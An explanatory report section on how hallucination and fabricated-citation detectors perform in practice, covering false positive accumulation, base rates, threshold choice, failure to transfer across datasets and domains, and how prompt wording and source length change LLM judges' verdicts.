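A response with 30 claims gives a detector 30 chances to make a mistake. Suppose all the claims are correct, the false positive rate is 3 percent per claim, and the errors are independent. The chance that every claim passes is 0.97³⁰, or 40 percent, so the response has a 60 percent chance of at least one wrong flag. For n claims, the chance is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ.

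To reduce the chance of at least one false flag to 5 percent for a 30-claim response with no false claims, the false positive rate per claim would have to be about 0.17 percent. The chance of a flag also accumulates across false claims, which helps the detector catch bad responses. If a response contains three false claims and the detector has a 60 percent chance of catching each one, it catches at least one of them 94 percent of the time.

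Errors are often correlated. A detector that can't find the seabird report, for instance, may flag every claim that depends on it. Suppose that 10 percent of correct responses are about obscure subjects, where the detector flags 21 percent of claims, and that it flags 1 percent of claims in all other correct responses. The average is still 3 percent, but now only 33 percent of correct responses receive a wrong flag. These include nearly all the responses about obscure subjects and 26 percent of the others. If the claims in a response were always flagged together or not at all, the figure would be 3 percent.

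Correlation concentrates wrong flags in fewer responses without changing the average, which is 0.9 per response in all three cases. In the mixed example, a correct response about an obscure subject has 6.3 wrong flags on average, so a user who asks mostly about such subjects will find the detector almost useless.

### Screening a conference's references

The same arithmetic applies to citation checkers. NeurIPS received 21,575 submissions in 2025, according to The Decoder. Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026), in *HalluCitation Matters*, extracted an average of 42 references from each of 17,842 papers on language processing. The calculation below uses rounded assumptions:

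- The conference receives 20,000 papers with 40 references each, or 800,000 references.
- Of these, 0.4 percent (3,200) are fabricated. Badalova and Mayr cite an estimate of 0.39 percent for papers posted on arXiv in 2025.
- The checker catches 90 percent of the fabricated references, or 2,880.
- Wrong flags are independent of one another.

| False positive rate | Wrong flags | Precision | Papers with 40 genuine references that receive a wrong flag |
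|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 398,400 | 0.7% | nearly 100% |
| 5% | 39,840 | 7% | 87% |
| 0.5% | 3,984 | 42% | 18% |
| 0.05% | 398 | 88% | 2% |

With a false positive rate of 5 percent, the average paper receives two wrong flags. At two minutes per flag, checking the flags by hand would take the conference about 1,400 hours. Precision also depends on the base rate, and would be about 2.5 percent at the 0.14 percent rate that İlter found in surveys of AI research.

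A false positive rate of 5 percent is realistic for a simple checker. The automatic matching in *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026) found 95.1 percent of references and left 4.9 percent for further processing. *HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) measured false positive rates between 4.3 and 70.2 percent for twelve language models working without search and one tool that only looked up DOIs. The DOI tool had the lowest rate but caught only 22 percent of the bad references. Giving GPT-5.1 access to databases raised its recall from 84 to 97 percent. Its false positive rate also rose, from 41 to 48 percent, because it tended to flag a reference as soon as one lookup found no match.

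Some results from actual screening are close to the second row of the table. Denny and colleagues confirmed only 6.5 percent of their suspicious references. GPTZero's screening of 300 ICLR papers suggests a much lower false positive rate. Its reviewers confirmed no hallucination in 40 of the 90 flagged papers. If these 40 and the 210 unflagged papers had 40 genuine references each, the rate was about 0.4 percent per reference. At the 47 percent rate that Shi and colleagues measured for GPTZero, nearly every paper would have had a flag, so that rate cannot have applied in this screening unless the company removed most of the flags before counting them.

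Tests on papers already known to contain fabrications overstate a checker's precision. In *Is This the Real Life?*, Stringhini and Blackburn (2026) ran their checker, Hallucinator, on 50 NeurIPS papers in which GPTZero had found fake references. It flagged 172 of 2,649 references, and 107 of the flags (62 percent) were correct. Its false positive rate was about 2.6 percent. But 4 percent of the references in these papers were fake, ten times the rate assumed above. If only 0.4 percent were fake, the same false positive rate and a recall of 90 percent would give a precision of about 12 percent.

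### Choosing a threshold

The right threshold depends on what each kind of mistake costs. Let M be the cost of a missed hallucination, W the cost of a wrong flag, and p the probability that an output is hallucinated. Passing the output costs pM on average, and flagging it costs (1 − p)W. Flagging is therefore cheaper when

p > W / (W + M).

If a miss is 20 times as bad as a wrong flag, the detector should flag anything with more than about a 5 percent chance of being a hallucination. The threshold rises to about 95 percent if a wrong flag is 20 times as bad as a miss.

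A detector's estimate of the probability that an output is hallucinated has to reflect the base rate where the detector is used. Suppose a detector gives an output a probability of 0.9, or odds of 9 to 1, and this was accurate on test data where half the outputs were hallucinated. If only 1.7 percent of outputs are hallucinated in use, and hallucinated and non-hallucinated outputs otherwise look the same as in the test data, the odds become 9 × 0.017/0.983, or about 0.16 to 1. That is a probability of about 13 percent.

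Many false positives are acceptable when a flag only prompts someone to take a second look. Lin and colleagues suggest using the trained Qwen3-32B this way, to choose peer reviews for a person or a stronger model to check. A conference organiser would read 272 reviews instead of 1,161 and still find all 20 hallucinations. Claude Opus 4.7 missed three but raised 249 fewer wrong flags, so Qwen is the better choice only if missing a hallucination is more than 83 times as bad as a wrong flag. That is plausible if a wrong flag takes a few minutes to check and a missed error could lead to the rejection of a good paper.

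False positives do much more harm when a flag can lead directly to a penalty. GPTZero will check every reference in papers submitted to EMNLP, a language processing conference. A single unverifiable reference may get a paper rejected and its authors barred from submitting to the conference in 2026 and 2027. If flags triggered such penalties automatically, one penalty in ten would be undeserved even at 90 percent precision.

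A conference can raise the threshold by requiring several flags in one paper. Fabricated references tend to cluster (11 of the 13 that İlter found were in two papers), while many wrong flags occur alone. Sakai and colleagues checked all 2,950 papers that their program flagged and confirmed a fabricated reference in 295. The table shows how the results change with the number of flags required.

| Flags required | Papers flagged | Papers with a confirmed fabrication | Precision | Share of the 295 papers caught |
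|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,950 | 295 | 10% | 100% |
| 2 | 694 | 172 | 25% | 58% |
| 3 | 168 | 96 | 57% | 33% |
| 4 | 77 | 59 | 77% | 20% |
| 5 | 49 | 42 | 86% | 14% |

No threshold in the table would be a good basis for automatic rejection. Even with at least five flags required, 7 of the 49 flagged papers had no confirmed fabrication, and the rule would have missed 253 of the 295 papers with confirmed fabrications. The true share caught is probably even lower, because the team checked only papers with at least one flag.

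Conferences have had people check flagged papers before rejecting them. ICLR (2026) reports that its checker had "a significant false positive rate" and, for example, flagged papers whose non-English titles the authors had translated. At least three people reviewed each flagged paper before the conference could reject it, and authors could appeal. ACL, a language processing conference, rejected more than 100 accepted papers, but only after experts confirmed that the references did not exist. With such a review, a wrong flag usually leads to a few minutes of checking rather than a rejected paper, so a conference can set a lower threshold and catch more fabrications.

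## Why accuracy in one domain or dataset does not carry over to another

Estimating a detector's precision requires its recall and false positive rate, which people usually take from a published test. But both rates can change when the detector is used on other text, as they did when Lin and colleagues tested theirs on real peer reviews after testing it on inserted errors.

A detector's results can differ widely between two tests on the same dataset. RAGTruth is a popular collection of answers, summaries and descriptions that language models wrote from supplied material. *OpenHalDet* reports an AUROC between 0.60 and 0.80 for the probe PRISM on RAGTruth, depending on which model's activations it uses. *PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) reports 0.39 for the same probe and dataset, which is worse than guessing.

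Both tests used RAGTruth, but in very different ways. For OpenHalDet, each model wrote new responses to RAGTruth's prompts, and GPT-4o-mini labelled them. Hussain and Kantarcioglu took 500 responses with human labels, ran a different model over the text, and wrote their own version of PRISM.

### What a score depends on

Belikova and Rykov argue that a score describes a detector and a benchmark together, not the detector alone. They write it as

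S(d; B) = E[μ(ℓ̂, ℓ)]

where d is the detector, B the benchmark, and ℓ the benchmark's label for an example. ℓ̂ is the detector's output after conversion to the same kind of label, μ measures how well the two agree, and E is the average over the benchmark's examples. The same detector can therefore get a different score if the examples, the labelling rule, the conversion or the measure changes.

Benchmarks differ in where their errors come from. Some collect natural errors, which models made during ordinary tasks, while others contain synthetic errors that somebody wrote or requested. Belikova and Rykov add an intermediate group, in which models make real errors under conditions that provoke them. In PsiloQA, for example, the developers withheld the text that a model needed to answer the questions.

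Benchmarks also use different labelling rules. Many have a single "hallucinated" label for contradictions, unsupported additions and faulty inferences, but FaithBench has a separate category for benign hallucinations. Two benchmarks can therefore give different labels to the same harmless addition, such as claim B in the island example.

The unit of annotation matters most when a detector has to mark the exact words that are wrong. Suppose a summary of the seabird report contains the phrase "390 pairs in 2024". An annotator marks the whole phrase as an error, and a detector marks only "390". A measure that requires identical boundaries gives the detector 0. Character-level F1 gives it 0.30, because the detector marked 3 of the phrase's 17 characters and nothing outside the phrase. A measure that accepts any marking inside the annotated phrase gives it 1.

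Belikova and Rykov tested measures of how well a detector's marked errors match a reference. They used Mu-SHROOM, a dataset in which several people marked the errors in each text, and treated one person's markings as the detector's output and everyone else's combined markings as the reference. In the 376 cases where the one person's markings lay strictly inside the reference, the average score was 0.03 on the measure that looks for identical boundaries, 0.61 on the one that compares characters, and 1.00 on the one that checks for containment. The weakness of the containment measure is that marking a single character in each error also scores 1.00.

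### Errors written to order

Tests on synthetic errors can make hallucination detection look almost solved. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues, 2026) compared detectors on synthetic and natural errors, including those in its new benchmark, TRIVIA+.

The questions and source texts came from five existing datasets, and the answers came from Gemma 7B, Mixtral 8x7B and an unnamed commercial model from 2024. To find more errors for the same annotation effort, the researchers kept only questions on which the commercial model's answer shared almost no wording with the reference answer. Annotators then labelled each sentence by whether the source supported it. Of the 3,224 answers, 1,123 (35 percent) were unfaithful. The errors are natural, but selecting questions this way made them more common.

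TRIVIA+ uses a strict faithfulness standard, under which one unsupported sentence makes the whole answer unfaithful. In a worked example, an answer about the Battle of Gettysburg mentions "over 50,000 casualties". The source gives no casualty figure, so the answer counts as hallucinated, although historians' usual estimate is about 51,000. A detector designed to check factuality would be marked wrong for accepting it.

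The table compares three detectors on TRIVIA+, the question-answering part of RAGTruth, and HaluEval, for which GPT-3.5 was prompted to write wrong answers. The false positive rates are estimates calculated from the published precision, recall and accuracy.

| Detector | F1, HaluEval | F1, RAGTruth | F1, TRIVIA+ | False positive rate, HaluEval | False positive rate, RAGTruth | False positive rate, TRIVIA+ |
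|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned Mistral 7B | 0.996 | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.1% | 9% | 30% |
| LLM judge (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) | 0.83 | 0.62 | 0.69 | 24% | 20% | 29% |
| SelfCheckGPT (GPT-4-mini) | 0.87 | 0.34 | 0.61 | 10% | 77% | 47% |

The fine-tuned detector was nearly perfect on the synthetic errors and much worse on the natural ones. Chen and colleagues found a possible reason when they used an entailment model to map the answers so that similar texts lay close together. HaluEval's hallucinations were separate from its correct answers, while in RAGTruth and TRIVIA+ the two were mixed together. A detector can apparently recognise the style of answers that a model wrote to be wrong, which natural errors lack.

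The fine-tuned detector's F1 was almost the same on the two natural datasets, but it wrongly flagged about 9 percent of the correct answers in RAGTruth and 30 percent of those in TRIVIA+. The F1 scores were similar partly because hallucinations were about twice as common in TRIVIA+.

SelfCheckGPT had a recall of 0.94 and a precision of 0.21 on RAGTruth, so it caught nearly every hallucination but about four in five of its flags were wrong. Flagging every answer would have given a precision of about 0.18. SelfCheckGPT's AUROC was only 0.58, which means its scores barely separated hallucinated answers from the rest. Chen and colleagues chose its threshold to maximise F1 on the test data, and with such weak scores that meant flagging nearly everything.

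Chen and colleagues fine-tuned the Mistral detector separately on each dataset's training examples, so these results do not measure transfer. They show that the datasets differ in difficulty even when the detector is fine-tuned on each one. A detector trained only on HaluEval would probably do worse on natural errors than the table suggests.

### Clues that have nothing to do with truth

A detector can also score well by using a clue that happens to accompany the errors in one dataset. Hussain and Kantarcioglu looked for such clues in a study of 22 detection methods, 12 models and 6 datasets. Their prompts for four of the datasets, including HaluEval, contained the text of the answers, so a probe could respond to differences in wording without any sign that the model was uncertain.

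The DRIFT paper tests a probe that classifies how a model's activations change between layers. The probe had an AUROC of 0.96 on HaluEval, but a control that ignored the model and used a simple text-similarity score to compare the wording of the hallucinated and reference answers had 0.98. On answers the model had written freely, the probe's AUROC dropped to 0.62, losing about three quarters of its margin over chance.

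RAGTruth has no answers in its prompts, but it contains a different clue. Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*, found it by splitting the dataset into its three tasks. One task is to turn structured data into prose, and only its prompts contain JSON, a format for such data. Models hallucinate far more often on that task than on the other two. The published figures imply these counts for the 450 test responses written by Llama 2 7B:

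| Task | Hallucinated | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Turning data into text | 123 | 27 |
| Answering questions | 52 | 98 |
| Summarising | 51 | 99 |

Dubanowska and colleagues built a "naive" detector that flags every response to a data-to-text prompt and passes everything else. It catches 123 of the 226 hallucinations (54 percent) and wrongly flags 27 of the 224 correct responses (12 percent). For a detector with only two possible scores, the AUROC is

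½ + ½ × (recall − false positive rate) = ½ + ½ × (0.54 − 0.12) = 0.71.

One detector gives every response within a task the same score, so its AUROC within each task is exactly 0.5 and it cannot separate wrong responses from correct ones. Yet its overall AUROC is close to those of SAPLMA (0.70) and ReDeEP (0.73 to 0.75), two well-known detectors that use the model's internals.

ReDeEP also seems to have relied on the type of task. One version had an AUROC of 0.73 over all the responses, but only 0.64 on question answering, 0.58 on summaries and 0.40 on data-to-text. The activations contained information about the task type, since a simple classifier could use them to identify the data-to-text prompts without error.

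The naive detector's false positive rate of 12 percent is an average over three very different tasks. It wrongly flags none of the correct summaries but all of the correct responses that turn data into text. RAGTruth avoids this problem by reporting results separately for each task, and Dubanowska and colleagues recommend testing any new detector against naive rules like this one.

### Training on one dataset and testing on another

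Detectors can perform near chance when a clue they relied on in one dataset is missing from another. Dubanowska and colleagues trained four kinds of classifier on RAGTruth, using Llama 2 7B's activations, and tested them on SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages. The AUROCs were between 0.48 and 0.55, where 0.50 is chance level. ReDeEP needs no training but has settings to tune. With settings tuned on RAGTruth, a version using Llama 3 8B scored 0.50 on another dataset, Dolly, compared with 0.62 when tuned on Dolly.

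Small changes to the text can make a detector unreliable. Dubanowska and colleagues cite Levinstein and Herrmann (2024), who found that the accuracy of the detector SAPLMA fell to chance when the test sentences were negated.

Hussain and Kantarcioglu trained DRIFT on each of their six datasets and tested it on all of them, using activations from Llama 3.3 70B. The table gives the AUROCs, with bold marking results where the training and test datasets were the same.

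| Trained on | HaluEval | MedHallu (medicine) | TruthfulQA | Legal | RAGTruth | HaluBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval | **0.64** | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.73 |
| MedHallu | 0.49 | **0.40** | 0.48 | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.33 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.52 | 0.52 | **0.60** | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.59 |
| Legal | 0.59 | 0.50 | 0.50 | **0.48** | 0.46 | 0.35 |
| RAGTruth | 0.45 | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.46 | **0.44** | 0.31 |
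| HaluBench | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.60 | 0.48 | 0.52 | **0.80** |

The 30 results on unfamiliar datasets average 0.50, which is chance. This is weaker evidence against transfer than it seems, because half of the probes also failed on the dataset they were trained on and had nothing useful to transfer. The probe trained on HaluBench is the most informative case, because it scored 0.80 on HaluBench but no more than 0.60 on any other dataset.

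Some AUROCs on HaluBench are far below 0.5. An AUROC of 0.31 means the probe usually gave a correct answer a higher hallucination score than a wrong one. Flagging high scores there would produce more false positives than flagging answers at random.

Hussain and Kantarcioglu's figures are inconsistent. They write that every method scored between 0.43 and 0.57 on RAGTruth, and they conclude that detection from activations remains unsolved there. But their main table gives 0.39 for PRISM and 0.78 for a method that measures how much activations vary across several answers. A score of 0.78 is too high to be chance in a sample of this size. If it is correct, one method works on RAGTruth and the conclusion is wrong. DRIFT's score on MedHallu is 0.40 in the transfer table, 0.55 in the main table and 0.89 in an appendix. The broad pattern agrees with Dubanowska and colleagues' findings, but the individual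 numbers warrant caution.

### Law, medicine and other subjects

In *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, Vaddi and Vaddi (2026) tested whether a detector built for one area, such as general knowledge, works in another, such as law. Their detectors were classifiers that use a small number of individual neurons. They collected 1,000 questions in each of six areas: general knowledge, law, finance, science, morality and computer code. For each of five models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, they trained a classifier on each area and tested it on all six.

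The classifiers averaged an AUROC of 0.78 when tested in the domain they were trained on and 0.56 when tested in a different one. Those trained on legal questions averaged 0.80 on other legal questions, about the same as in finance (0.81) and science (0.80), so law was not especially difficult in itself. Classifiers trained and tested on code averaged only 0.59.

The legal and financial areas differed in task as well as subject. The legal task was to identify the holding of a case, and the financial one was to classify the sentiment of a phrase. Vaddi and Vaddi counted any wrong answer as a hallucination, including misjudged sentiment. Some of the drop may therefore come from the change of task, and a classifier might transfer better between two subjects with the same kind of question.

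Hussain and Kantarcioglu's results for law are much worse. SAPLMA had an AUROC of 0.48 even when trained and tested on the same legal dataset, and nearly all the other methods were also close to chance. In medicine, SAPLMA scored 0.57. The difficulty of a legal benchmark evidently varies widely with its questions and labels, so a good result on one is weak evidence about another.

*HalluScan* compares six detection methods on three sets of questions that it calls scientific, open-domain and commonsense. Asking a model to rate its own answer had an AUROC of 0.71 on the scientific questions and 0.72 on the commonsense ones, but only 0.56 on the open-domain ones. An entailment model had an AUROC of 0.62 on scientific questions and 0.41 on open-domain ones. The highest AUROC on any set was 0.93, for checking whether repeated answers to commonsense questions agree, but this figure is based on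 only five hallucinations.

The study also reversed the scores of three methods after seeing the results, because they had tended to rate correct answers as more suspicious than wrong ones. On commonsense questions, this raised the AUROC of semantic entropy from 0.30 to 0.70. According to the paper, correct answers seemed more suspicious because small models repeated common misconceptions consistently but worded correct answers in many ways. The models had only 1.5 to 3 billion parameters, so larger ones may behave differently. Without labelled examples from the same setting, someone using semantic entropy would not know to reverse its scores and would flag mainly correct answers.

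The reversal didn't help everywhere. The method that retrieved outside evidence had a pooled AUROC of 0.454 after it, which implies 0.546 before.

HalluScan's thresholds also transferred badly, mainly because the models' error rates differed so much between datasets. The models gave wrong answers to 93 percent of the scientific questions, 74 percent of the open-domain ones and 2.5 percent of the commonsense ones. Thresholds chosen on the scientific questions had an average F1 of 0.85 on those questions, 0.82 on the open-domain ones and 0.06 on the commonsense ones. Flagging every answer would have given F1 scores of 0.96, 0.85 and 0.05 respectively (2b/(1 + b), where b is the error rate). The thresholds therefore did no better than flagging everything on the scientific and open-domain questions, and only slightly better on the commonsense ones, so the similar scores on the first two sets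 don't show that the thresholds transferred well.

The base rate of unfaithful answers can differ even within a single benchmark. In TRIVIA+, 14 percent of the answers about COVID-19 were unfaithful, compared with 50 percent of the answers to DROP questions, which require reasoning over paragraphs. If the LLM judge in the earlier table had the same recall (82 percent) and false positive rate (29 percent) on both, its precision would be 74 percent on DROP and 32 percent on the COVID-19 questions.

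### Other tasks and other languages

OpenHalDet covers a wider range of tasks under one procedure. The table gives AUROCs for four detectors with Llama 3.1 8B.

| Task | Perplexity | SelfCheckGPT (entailment version) | SAPLMA | PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answering questions | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| Writing from supplied material (RAGTruth) | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.80 |
| Summarising news | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.68 |
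| School mathematics | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.81 |
| Applying scientific theorems | 0.64 | 0.53 | 0.70 | 0.81 |
| Writing code | 0.64 | 0.55 | 0.71 | 0.68 |
| Using software tools | 0.83 | 0.66 | 0.93 | 0.87 |
| Multilingual reading questions | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.68 | 0.61 |

The detectors' ranking changes from task to task. PRISM is the best of the four detectors on questions and the worst on the multilingual test. SelfCheckGPT does well in mathematics but is close to chance on scientific theorems. Every detector in the benchmark does poorly on summaries, scoring below 0.70 with each of the four main models.

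These figures are probably better than a new user would get. OpenHalDet splits each dataset into training and test examples, so the probes were trained on material similar to the test material. The labels come from GPT-4o-mini, which makes mistakes. None of the more than 500 scores in the main results is below 0.50, although many are very close to it. Weak detectors would normally score below 0.50 about as often as above it, so the developers may have reversed some scores, as in HalluScan.

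The multilingual test uses Belebele, a set of multiple-choice questions about short passages in many languages. Detectors' scores fell in some cases and rose in others. With Llama 3.1 8B, PRISM's score dropped from 0.82 on ordinary questions to 0.61 on Belebele. With the smaller Llama 3.2 3B, the perplexity detector's score rose from 0.71 to 0.79. But the comparison does not isolate the effect of language, because the ordinary questions are in several formats and most have no answer options. The results also combine all the languages, so the table would not show if a detector worked well in Spanish but failed in Swahili.

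HalluScan and PARALLAX used only English. HalluScan warns that entailment models may do poorly in other languages because developers train them mainly on English text. That is plausible, but measuring how much of a detector's error comes from the language itself would require testing it on the same questions and answers in each language.

### Evidence that some detectors carry over

The strongest positive result comes from Hussain and Kantarcioglu's study, which also found many failures. They tested SAPLMA and DRIFT on HaluBench, which has questions from several subjects, with 12 models from six families. Both had an average AUROC of 0.88, and DRIFT's ranged from 0.77 to 0.92. The probes are simple and the models range from 3.8 to 72 billion parameters, so the signal is not specific to one model.

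But each model had its own probe, trained on HaluBench examples, so this shows that the method works on many models, not that a single trained detector does. A small pilot study in *CHORD* (2026) tested trained detectors, including SAPLMA, across three models with about 8 billion parameters each. The detectors worked on the model they were trained on but dropped to near chance on the others.

It is also unclear how much of the HaluBench result comes from wording, because the paper reports two different scores for the text-similarity control there. The main table gives 0.77, which would make the probes' advantage over the control fairly modest, but a diagram gives about 0.50.

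Retraining may not need much labelled data. On TruthfulQA, Hussain and Kantarcioglu found that both probes came close to their best results with about 250 labelled examples. A hospital or law firm could label 250 of its own model's answers, provided its experts can agree on the labels and the answers contain enough errors to learn from. Retraining would not help where the probes fail even when trained on local data, as they did on RAGTruth.

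A few detectors do transfer between datasets. After training on HaluEval, DRIFT reached an AUROC of 0.73 on HaluBench, well above chance. Hussain and Kantarcioglu attribute this to the similarity of the two datasets, but elsewhere they classify HaluEval as having the answers in the prompt and HaluBench as freely generated. *UHP Detection* (2026) reports good transfer in both directions between two benchmarks for models that answer questions about images, but both benchmarks consist of yes-or-no questions, so the format hardly changed. Researchers have also begun to study transfer as a separate problem. *Beyond In-Domain Detection* (2026) defines the task as training a detector on one domain so that it works on several others.

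False positive rates can vary less between datasets when a detector needs no training on a particular one. Chen and colleagues' LLM judge, which used Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the same prompt throughout, had a false positive rate of 20 to 29 percent on HaluEval, RAGTruth, TRIVIA+ and Dolly. The fine-tuned detector's rate ranged from 0.1 to 30 percent on the three datasets where they tested it. The judge was still not very accurate, though a newer model would probably make fewer mistakes. The judge's precision also varied, from 78 percent on HaluEval to 48 percent on RAGTruth, mainly because half of HaluEval's answers were hallucinated and fewer than a fifth of RAGTruth's were.

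## How the prompt and the length of the context change the verdict

A detector's false positive rate can change even when the detector, the subject and the claims stay the same. This can happen when an LLM judge receives different instructions, when the source is longer or in a different order, or when the model that wrote the answer had a different prompt. Some of these changes only make the detector stricter or more lenient, which a new threshold can correct, but others make it worse at telling correct claims from incorrect ones.

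### A shifted threshold and a weaker detector

Suppose a detector scores three correct answers at 0.2, 0.4 and 0.9, and three wrong ones at 0.7, 1.2 and 1.6. With a threshold of 0.6, it flags all three wrong answers and one correct one. A wrong answer outscores a correct one in eight of the nine possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.89.

A new prompt that halves every score leaves the AUROC unchanged, and lowering the threshold to 0.3 restores the original verdicts exactly.

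If the new prompt instead gives the correct answers scores of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.45 and the wrong answers scores of 0.15, 0.3 and 0.8, the AUROC drops to 0.67. Changing the threshold can't restore the old results. Catching all three errors now requires a threshold below 0.15, which also flags two of the three correct answers.

An LLM judge that answers yes or no has no visible threshold, but its instructions affect how much doubt it takes to produce a flag. If new instructions raise both recall and the false positive rate, the judge may only have become stricter. If they raise the false positive rate but not recall, the judge has become worse.

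### Support and truth

Some prompts have the judge check whether a source supports a claim rather than whether the claim is true. For TRIVIA+ and other datasets, Chen and colleagues instructed the judge model to use only the article and to count any factual claim that the article does not support as hallucinated. Claim B, "the island lies in the Irish Sea", counts as hallucinated under this prompt, but a judge asked whether it is true should accept it.

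*Play Favorites* (2025), a study of bias in LLM judges, uses a prompt that makes the verdict depend on the task. An answer is unfaithful if it clearly contradicts the context, or if it departs from the context in a task such as summarising. In other tasks, the answering model may draw on its own knowledge, "even if unverifiable". So Claim B would fail in a summary of the seabird report but pass in a reply to a general question about seabirds.

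Chen and colleagues' guidelines for human annotators include a real case much like claim B. An answer about the film *Toy Story 5* identified Pete Docter as Pixar's chief creative officer. The article quoted Docter but did not give his position, so the right label was "not mentioned". Annotators may look up general concepts online under the guidelines, but not facts about specific people, dates or events.

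If a judge checks whether a source supports a claim, a new threshold can't make it check whether the claim is true, because the seabird report supports "the Irish Sea" no more than "the Baltic Sea". Changing the question, however, helped most of the judges that Valjakka and colleagues tested.

### The same question in other words

Rewording a question can change the verdict even if the meaning stays the same. In *JudgeSense*, Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) asked 25 judges whether each of 250 statements was true. They varied the wording of the question, such as asking whether a statement was "factually correct" or "accurate". Judges sometimes give different verdicts on an identical prompt, so the researchers repeated each prompt and subtracted that noise.

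Rewording the prompt reduced agreement between verdicts by an average of 5.7 percentage points beyond the variation seen when the same prompt is repeated. Claude Opus 4.7 gave the same verdict 99 percent of the time when the prompt was identical and 96 percent when it was reworded. For the much smaller Llama 3 8B, the figures were 99.8 and 88.4 percent. Verdicts can change in either direction, so rewording doesn't necessarily raise the false positive rate, but whether a particular claim is flagged depends partly on arbitrary wording. The judges had no source text in this test, and the effect may differ when they have one.

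Ratings were less stable than yes-or-no verdicts. When the judges rated the coherence of summaries from 1 to 5, rewording the prompt lowered agreement by 18 points. Merging the ratings into "high" and "low" reduced the drop to about 7 points.

The software used to run a judge can also affect how consistent its verdicts are. Claude Haiku 4.5 always repeated its factual verdicts when the team called it directly, but repeated them only 91 percent of the time when an agent program sent it the items in batches of fifty. The batching or the program's hidden settings could explain the difference.

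A majority vote over repeated runs removes random noise but not the effect of the prompt's wording. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) ran two judges 20 times on each of ten questions, and for several questions the majority verdict changed with the prompt.

### Longer prompts and worked examples

Developers often try to improve a judge by rewriting its prompt. Chen and colleagues added three examples to the prompt that their judge, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, had got wrong, then ran the new prompt through Anthropic's tool for improving prompts. The table compares the original prompt with this "optimised" one. The false positive rates are calculated from the published precision, recall and accuracy.

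| Dataset | Recall, original | Recall, optimised | False positive rate, original | False positive rate, optimised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval | 87% | 90% | 24% | 24% |
| RAGTruth | 86% | 96% | 20% | 36% |
| Dolly | 66% | 79% | 27% | 49% |
| TRIVIA+ | 82% | 83% | 29% | 34% |

The optimised prompt raised F1 slightly on HaluEval, from 0.83 to 0.84. On RAGTruth, it caught more hallucinations but wrongly flagged many more correct answers, so precision fell from 0.48 to 0.37. The judge had mainly become stricter. AUROC also fell, from 0.83 to 0.80, but for a yes-or-no judge this number describes a single operating point, and both prompts' results could lie on the same ROC curve. Performance on TRIVIA+ did get slightly worse, because the new prompt added false positives with almost no gain in recall. Someone who had tested the new prompt only on HaluEval would have adopted it without expecting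 more false positives.

Adding the three examples without the optimising step changed F1 by about 0.01 or less on every dataset. Seo, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying the Verifiers*, found larger gains from nine worked examples, three for each of the labels "attributable", "not attributable" and "contradictory". The examples improved 11 of the 12 models tested. The next table gives macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for each class, for five of those models. It also shows each model's acceptance rate on 159 claims that the team had set aside as ambiguous, calculated from the published shares for each kind of ambiguity.

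| Judge | Macro F1, no examples | Macro F1, nine examples | Ambiguous claims accepted, no examples | Ambiguous claims accepted, nine examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 85.4 | 88.7 | 86% | 60% |
| GPT-4o | 83.3 | 87.3 | 85% | 62% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 82.0 | 86.0 | 86% | 75% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 81.2 | 83.9 | 85% | 79% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67.2 | 73.9 | 89% | 63% |

Seo and colleagues suspect that examples help because the task has many edge cases that are hard to cover in an instruction. For instance, a document may give only a person's surname while the claim gives the full name. Writing a rule for every such case would make the prompt very long, whereas a few examples can show roughly how to judge them. The choice of examples made little difference. With four other sets of nine, GPT-4o scored between 86.4 and 87.4.

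The right-hand columns show that the examples made the judges stricter, which may explain part of the gain. A judge that was too lenient can score higher by becoming stricter, without getting any better at telling supported claims from unsupported ones. The one model that didn't improve, apparently Claude 3.7 Sonnet, fits this explanation. It was already strict, accepting only 56 percent of the ambiguous claims without examples and 39 percent with them. F1 alone can't show whether a judge became more discerning or only stricter. The prompts with and without examples also came from different templates, so other differences in wording may have contributed. Chen and colleagues' original prompt already spelled out criteria for inference and harmless additions, which may be why examples added so little there.

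*Reasoning's Razor* (2025) reports that letting a judge reason before it answers improves accuracy but can reduce recall at "critical operating points". A judge with better average accuracy may therefore still be the worse choice at the threshold a company needs.

### Longer sources

Chen and colleagues report that every detector they tested got sharply worse on TRIVIA+ when the source was longer than 5,000 characters. But 28 percent of the answers for those sources were hallucinated, compared with 40 percent for sources under 1,000 characters. A lower rate of hallucination alone reduces precision, and therefore F1. The last column estimates this effect by holding each detector's recall and false positive rate at their overall values.

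| Detector | F1, short sources | F1, long sources | Drop | Drop expected from the base rate alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLM judge, original prompt | 0.712 | 0.621 | 0.091 | 0.09 |
| LLM judge, three examples | 0.711 | 0.594 | 0.117 | 0.10 |
| LLM judge, optimised prompt | 0.701 | 0.535 | 0.166 | 0.10 |
| Fine-tuned Mistral 7B | 0.725 | 0.504 | 0.221 | 0.09 |
| SelfCheckGPT with GPT-4-mini | 0.700 | 0.506 | 0.194 | 0.11 |
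| SelfCheckGPT with Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.739 | 0.508 | 0.231 | 0.08 |

The base rate could explain the judge's entire drop with the original prompt, so these results are not evidence that long sources confused it. Its flags would still be less reliable on long sources, with an estimated precision of 52 percent compared with 65 percent on short ones. The fine-tuned detector's drop was more than twice what the base rate predicts, probably because the team had left the longest 16 percent of examples out of the detector's training data. With the optimised prompt, the judge also did worse than expected on long sources.

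These estimates are rough. The hallucination rates cover all 3,224 answers in the dataset, but the F1 scores cover only the 645 test answers. The questions about long sources may also differ from those about short ones.

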